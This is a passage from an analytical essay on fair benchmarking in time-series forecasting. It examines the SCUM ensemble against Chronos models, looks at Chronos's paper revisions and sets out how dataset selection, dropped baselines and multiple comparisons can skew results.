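On all four datasets, SCUM was at most 6 percent worse than the best of the three single models, while ETS and Theta each failed badly at least once. Its average error was 24 percent lower than that of ETS, 32 percent lower than Theta's and level with ARIMA's. Four datasets are a small sample, but they contain hourly and daily data quite unlike most of M4, and SCUM still avoided the worst forecast, which is its main strength.

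Chronos-T5 Large was more accurate than SCUM on three of the four datasets, all except Covid deaths, though Chronos had trained on the earlier parts of the rideshare and pedestrian data.

### Who gains from each choice

Critics can fairly call all four choices in the next table post-hoc selection, but they don't push a comparison in the same direction.

| Choice made after seeing results | Who gains |
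|---|---|
| Adopting a baseline because it succeeded in the past | The baseline, on the same or similar data |
| Adding a baseline because a reviewer or critic asks for it | Usually the baselines |
| Dropping a baseline that wins | The new model |
| Choosing datasets that suit one method | That method, whichever it is |

Adopting SCUM as a baseline because of its M4 results makes a test on M4 slightly too hard for the new model. The model's developer can reasonably object to this only if the model narrowly loses, since a model that beats SCUM on M4 has done so despite this disadvantage.

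Adding a baseline can never improve a new model's rank. If the model has to beat the best baseline, each addition also makes the test harder by chance. With equally good baselines and independent noise, the best of five looks $1.16\sigma$ too good on average, and the best of ten $1.54\sigma$. But a reviewer who asks for a serious alternative that the developer left out is mostly correcting a test that was too easy.

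Dropping a baseline has a larger effect. Suppose a new model and four baselines are all equally accurate, so luck alone decides the ranking. The new model comes first 20 percent of the time. If its developer can drop one baseline that beats it, that rises to 40 percent.

According to Hyndman, Bergmeir criticizes papers on pretrained models for statistical benchmarks that are "missing altogether, or highly selective". A baseline such as SCUM may be missing because the developer didn't know of it, lacked the computing time to run it, or dropped it after seeing the results. The published table looks the same in each case, so readers can't tell which happened.

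### SCUM in the Chronos changelog

The Chronos paper documents its revisions unusually well, with a changelog at the end that lists what changed between versions. In the third version, Ansari and colleagues added SCUM at the suggestion of an anonymous reviewer for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which published the paper in October 2024.

The Chronos team already had a good idea of how SCUM would do, because Shchur's test, posted in April 2024, had found the two about equally accurate. Adding SCUM could therefore only make Chronos look less dominant, but the team also knew that SCUM was unlikely to beat Chronos by much. The changelog doesn't show whether they would have added SCUM without the reviewer, or whether they would have added it as readily if Chronos had clearly lost that test.

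The second version had added three other pretrained models as baselines. In the corrected results, all three did worse than every version of Chronos on the zero-shot datasets. Adding them made Chronos look good, but adding SCUM did not. The changelog lists no dataset added or removed in either revision, so the team had chosen the test datasets before it added SCUM.

#### The corrected error

The same version fixed the off-by-one error in Chronos's bins. For a series averaging 1,000, a shift of one bin moves the forecast by about 7. The decoded numbers were wrong whatever score they produced, so correcting them was not a matter of judgement.

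Corrections can still bias a comparison, because developers look hardest for faults in their own model. The version that fixed Chronos also included an extreme WQL for SCUM on KDD Cup 2018. A method's developer would normally check a score like that for a bug. It may reflect a real failure of one of SCUM's members, but the Chronos team didn't have the same incentive to find out.

The fix and the new baseline appeared in the same version of the paper, so no version compares the faulty Chronos with SCUM. Readers can't tell from the paper how much the fix changed the comparison.

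#### One added word

An earlier version of the paper described Chronos as outperforming "local statistical models" in the zero-shot results. The third version changed this to "standalone local statistical models", a qualification that the relative MASE scores made necessary.

| Model | Relative MASE |
|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 Large | 0.823 |
| Chronos-T5 Base | 0.832 |
| SCUM | 0.838 |
| Chronos-T5 Small | 0.841 |
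| Chronos-T5 Mini | 0.850 |
| Chronos-GPT2 | 0.852 |
| Theta, the best standalone model | 0.875 |

All five Chronos models beat Theta, but three of them lost to SCUM. Without "standalone", the sentence would have been false for point forecasts.

Ansari and colleagues still make the broader claim in their summary of the results, where they write that Chronos models "comfortably outperform statistical baselines" on the zero-shot datasets. This is fair for the probabilistic forecasts, where the five models have a relative WQL between 0.645 and 0.687, compared with 0.728 for SCUM. It is wrong for MASE, on which only the two largest models beat SCUM, by 1.8 and 0.7 percent.

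The new wording is an accurate correction. The same part of the paper calls SCUM "strong", and SCUM's scores appear for every dataset it completed, so the change isn't evidence of an attempt to hide it. But a reader who doesn't know that "standalone" excludes ensembles could easily think the sentence claims a win over statistical forecasting in general.

### What a choice of datasets can do

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selective reporting can make a deliberately useless change look like an improvement. The archive is a collection of datasets for classification, the task of sorting whole series into categories. The paper takes a simple classifier, which compares two series by measuring the distance between them point by point, and modifies it to discard the first quarter of every series before comparing them. The modified classifier beat the original on all twenty hand-picked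 datasets but had no advantage on the full archive.

If a change is equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, the chance that it helps on all twenty datasets named beforehand is about one in a million. With 85 datasets to choose from, it would help on about 42 by luck, so finding twenty successes would be easy. The paper mentions published studies that used 22 of the archive's datasets, or 48 out of 85, without explaining the choice. It argues that readers can't rule out cherry-picking, though it doesn't accuse anyone of it.

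In the tests by Ansari and colleagues, at least 11 of the 24 models had the lowest MASE on at least one of the 27 zero-shot datasets, including ETS, Theta and two versions of Chronos. Researchers who used only one dataset could have presented any of these 11 models as the best.

The comparison between Chronos-T5 Large and SCUM is just as easy to skew. On the 23 datasets used earlier, Chronos's average error was only 0.5 percent lower than SCUM's. The next table shows how the result changes if somebody picks only four of those datasets.

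| Datasets | Chronos's average error compared with SCUM's |
|---|---|
| Texas electricity, cash withdrawals, car parts, M5 | 35% lower |
| All 23 | 0.5% lower |
| Exchange rates, Covid deaths, monthly tourism, M1 yearly | 26% higher |

Both selections include several subjects and more than one frequency, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to be suspicious.

Results from a few datasets can mislead even when nobody picks the datasets to favor a method. SCUM beat Chronos on 16 of the 23 datasets. If a researcher drew three of them at random, SCUM would win on all three 32 percent of the time and would look much better than Chronos, although the two methods are equal on average. With six datasets, the chance that SCUM wins on all of them falls to 8 percent. In an experiment on forecasting benchmarks, going from three datasets to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as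 the best by about 40 percent.

This kind of selection affects the result in the same way whether or not it is deliberate. Nixtla's 2024 test of Chronos used only competition data, which suited SCUM. A company that maintains statistical forecasting software would naturally use data from the famous competitions, and nothing in the exchange shows that Nixtla tried other datasets first and left them out.

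Researchers can also choose among metrics and training settings. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato et al., 2026) trained more than 3,500 neural networks on 14 datasets, using the leading models from a popular benchmark. Slight changes to the experimental set-up or the metric undermined the belief that newly published models were advancing the field. The paper recommends reproducible settings and statistical tests. Its networks are task-specific, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to pretrained models, but whether SCUM or Chronos-T5 Large ranks higher also depends on how researchers average the scores.

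### Declaring the baseline in advance

The simplest protection against dropping a baseline is to announce it before the test, as the M4 organisers did with Comb. A researcher can do the same for a single paper by publishing the baselines, datasets, error measure and rule for handling failed runs before starting the experiments.

The M5 forecasting competition gives an idea of how much it matters to make people choose beforehand. If the organisers had scored each team on its best submission in hindsight, instead of the one it chose beforehand, 62 percent more teams would have beaten the main benchmark.

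A baseline announced in advance can still be weak. Nobody can drop the four simple rules on TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines* page after a bad result, but beating them is little evidence that a model would also beat SCUM.

Announcing a baseline also achieves little when its results are already public. SCUM's M4 forecasts have been available since 2018, so a developer who names SCUM as the baseline for a new test on M4 knows the score to beat and can keep adjusting the model until it beats that score. For the announcement to be useful, the developer would have to make it before trying the model on M4, and outsiders can rarely check that.

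### Freezing the recipe and showing the variants

Naming SCUM as the baseline leaves many details open. For hourly data, researchers have used seasons of 24 or 168 hours, kept the last 1,000 observations, the last 5,000 or all of them, and combined three or four members by the mean or the median. These options alone make 24 versions. If all 24 were equally accurate and their noise had a correlation of 0.9, the worst would look about $0.6\sigma$ worse than it is. A developer who tried them all and reported the worst as "the statistical ensemble" would gain a small advantage from luck alone, and a much larger one if some versions really are less accurate.

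Specifying the baseline exactly in advance removes the freedom to choose it after results are known. Petropoulos and Svetunkov came close to doing this in 2018. They put their R scripts in the M4 competition's public repository and listed the version of every package, including *forecast* 8.2 for ETS and ARIMA. Anyone who installs those versions should get almost the same forecasts.

The SCUM class in aeon is a more convenient approximation. A paper that uses it should give the version and season length, and confirm that it kept the default members.

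A frozen recipe also keeps its mistakes, such as clipping negative forecasts to zero on temperature data. Researchers should fix these, but they should base any exceptions on the nature of the data and choose them before seeing any scores. It is reasonable to turn off clipping for all series that contain negative values, but turning it off only where it worsens the scores is post-hoc selection.

Where no single version is obviously right, reporting all of them is better than choosing one. If a new model beats SCUM with both season lengths and with both the mean and the median, the choice among those versions didn't decide the result. If the winner changes, readers should know that. Switching between the mean and the median or leaving out a member requires no new fitting, because the four members' forecasts already exist. Only changing the season length or the history requires running the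 models again.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers can adjust statistical tests for the number of comparisons they make. If each comparison has a 5 percent risk of a false win, ten independent comparisons have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false win. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten must meet a 0.5 percent threshold.

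A developer who tries ten versions of a model and reports that one of them beats SCUM needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because each version is another chance to win by luck. The correction is unnecessary if the claim is that one model beats all ten baselines, because the model has to pass every test.

For average ranks, a common choice is the Nemenyi test. It treats two of $k$ methods as different on $N$ datasets only if their average ranks are further apart than

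$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ grows slowly with the number of methods. For the 24 models and 27 zero-shot datasets in the Chronos paper, $q$ is about 3.6 and the required gap is about seven places. SCUM and Chronos-T5 Large are 0.28 places apart. SCUM ranked first, but by this test it was significantly better than only five of the other 23 models, which were the two naive methods and three weak pretrained ones.

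Much of that caution comes from comparing 24 models at once. A researcher who had named Chronos-T5 Large and SCUM beforehand could have tested just those two. Even then the result would have been unclear, because if the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, one or the other would win at least 16 of 23 about 9 percent of the time.

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if the researcher counts every comparison. Someone who tries 40 combinations of datasets and reports one will correct for only one. Statistical tests therefore need an advance plan or a public record of all the runs.

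### Waiting for new data

SCUM has not changed since 2018, so data recorded since then could not have influenced its design. Testing on those data removes any advantage SCUM may have had from luck in the M4 competition. Testing a pretrained model without the risk of leakage requires data recorded after the model was trained.

Even with later data, a researcher can still choose datasets that favour one method. In 2026, they could download dozens of series that began after 2018, run both methods on all of them and publish only the favourable ones. They can rule this out fully only by fixing the series, the models and the scoring rule before the outcomes exist. TS-Arena already works this way for its four simple baselines. Adding a frozen version of SCUM would give the platform a much stronger baseline for judging pretrained models, but would require refitting SCUM's four models for every forecast.

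The main drawback is how long the test takes. A test on hourly data can finish within weeks, but SCUM is strongest on monthly, quarterly and yearly series. A monthly test with M4's 18-month horizon that began in January 2027 would not finish until mid-2028, and by then developers would probably have replaced the pretrained models in it.
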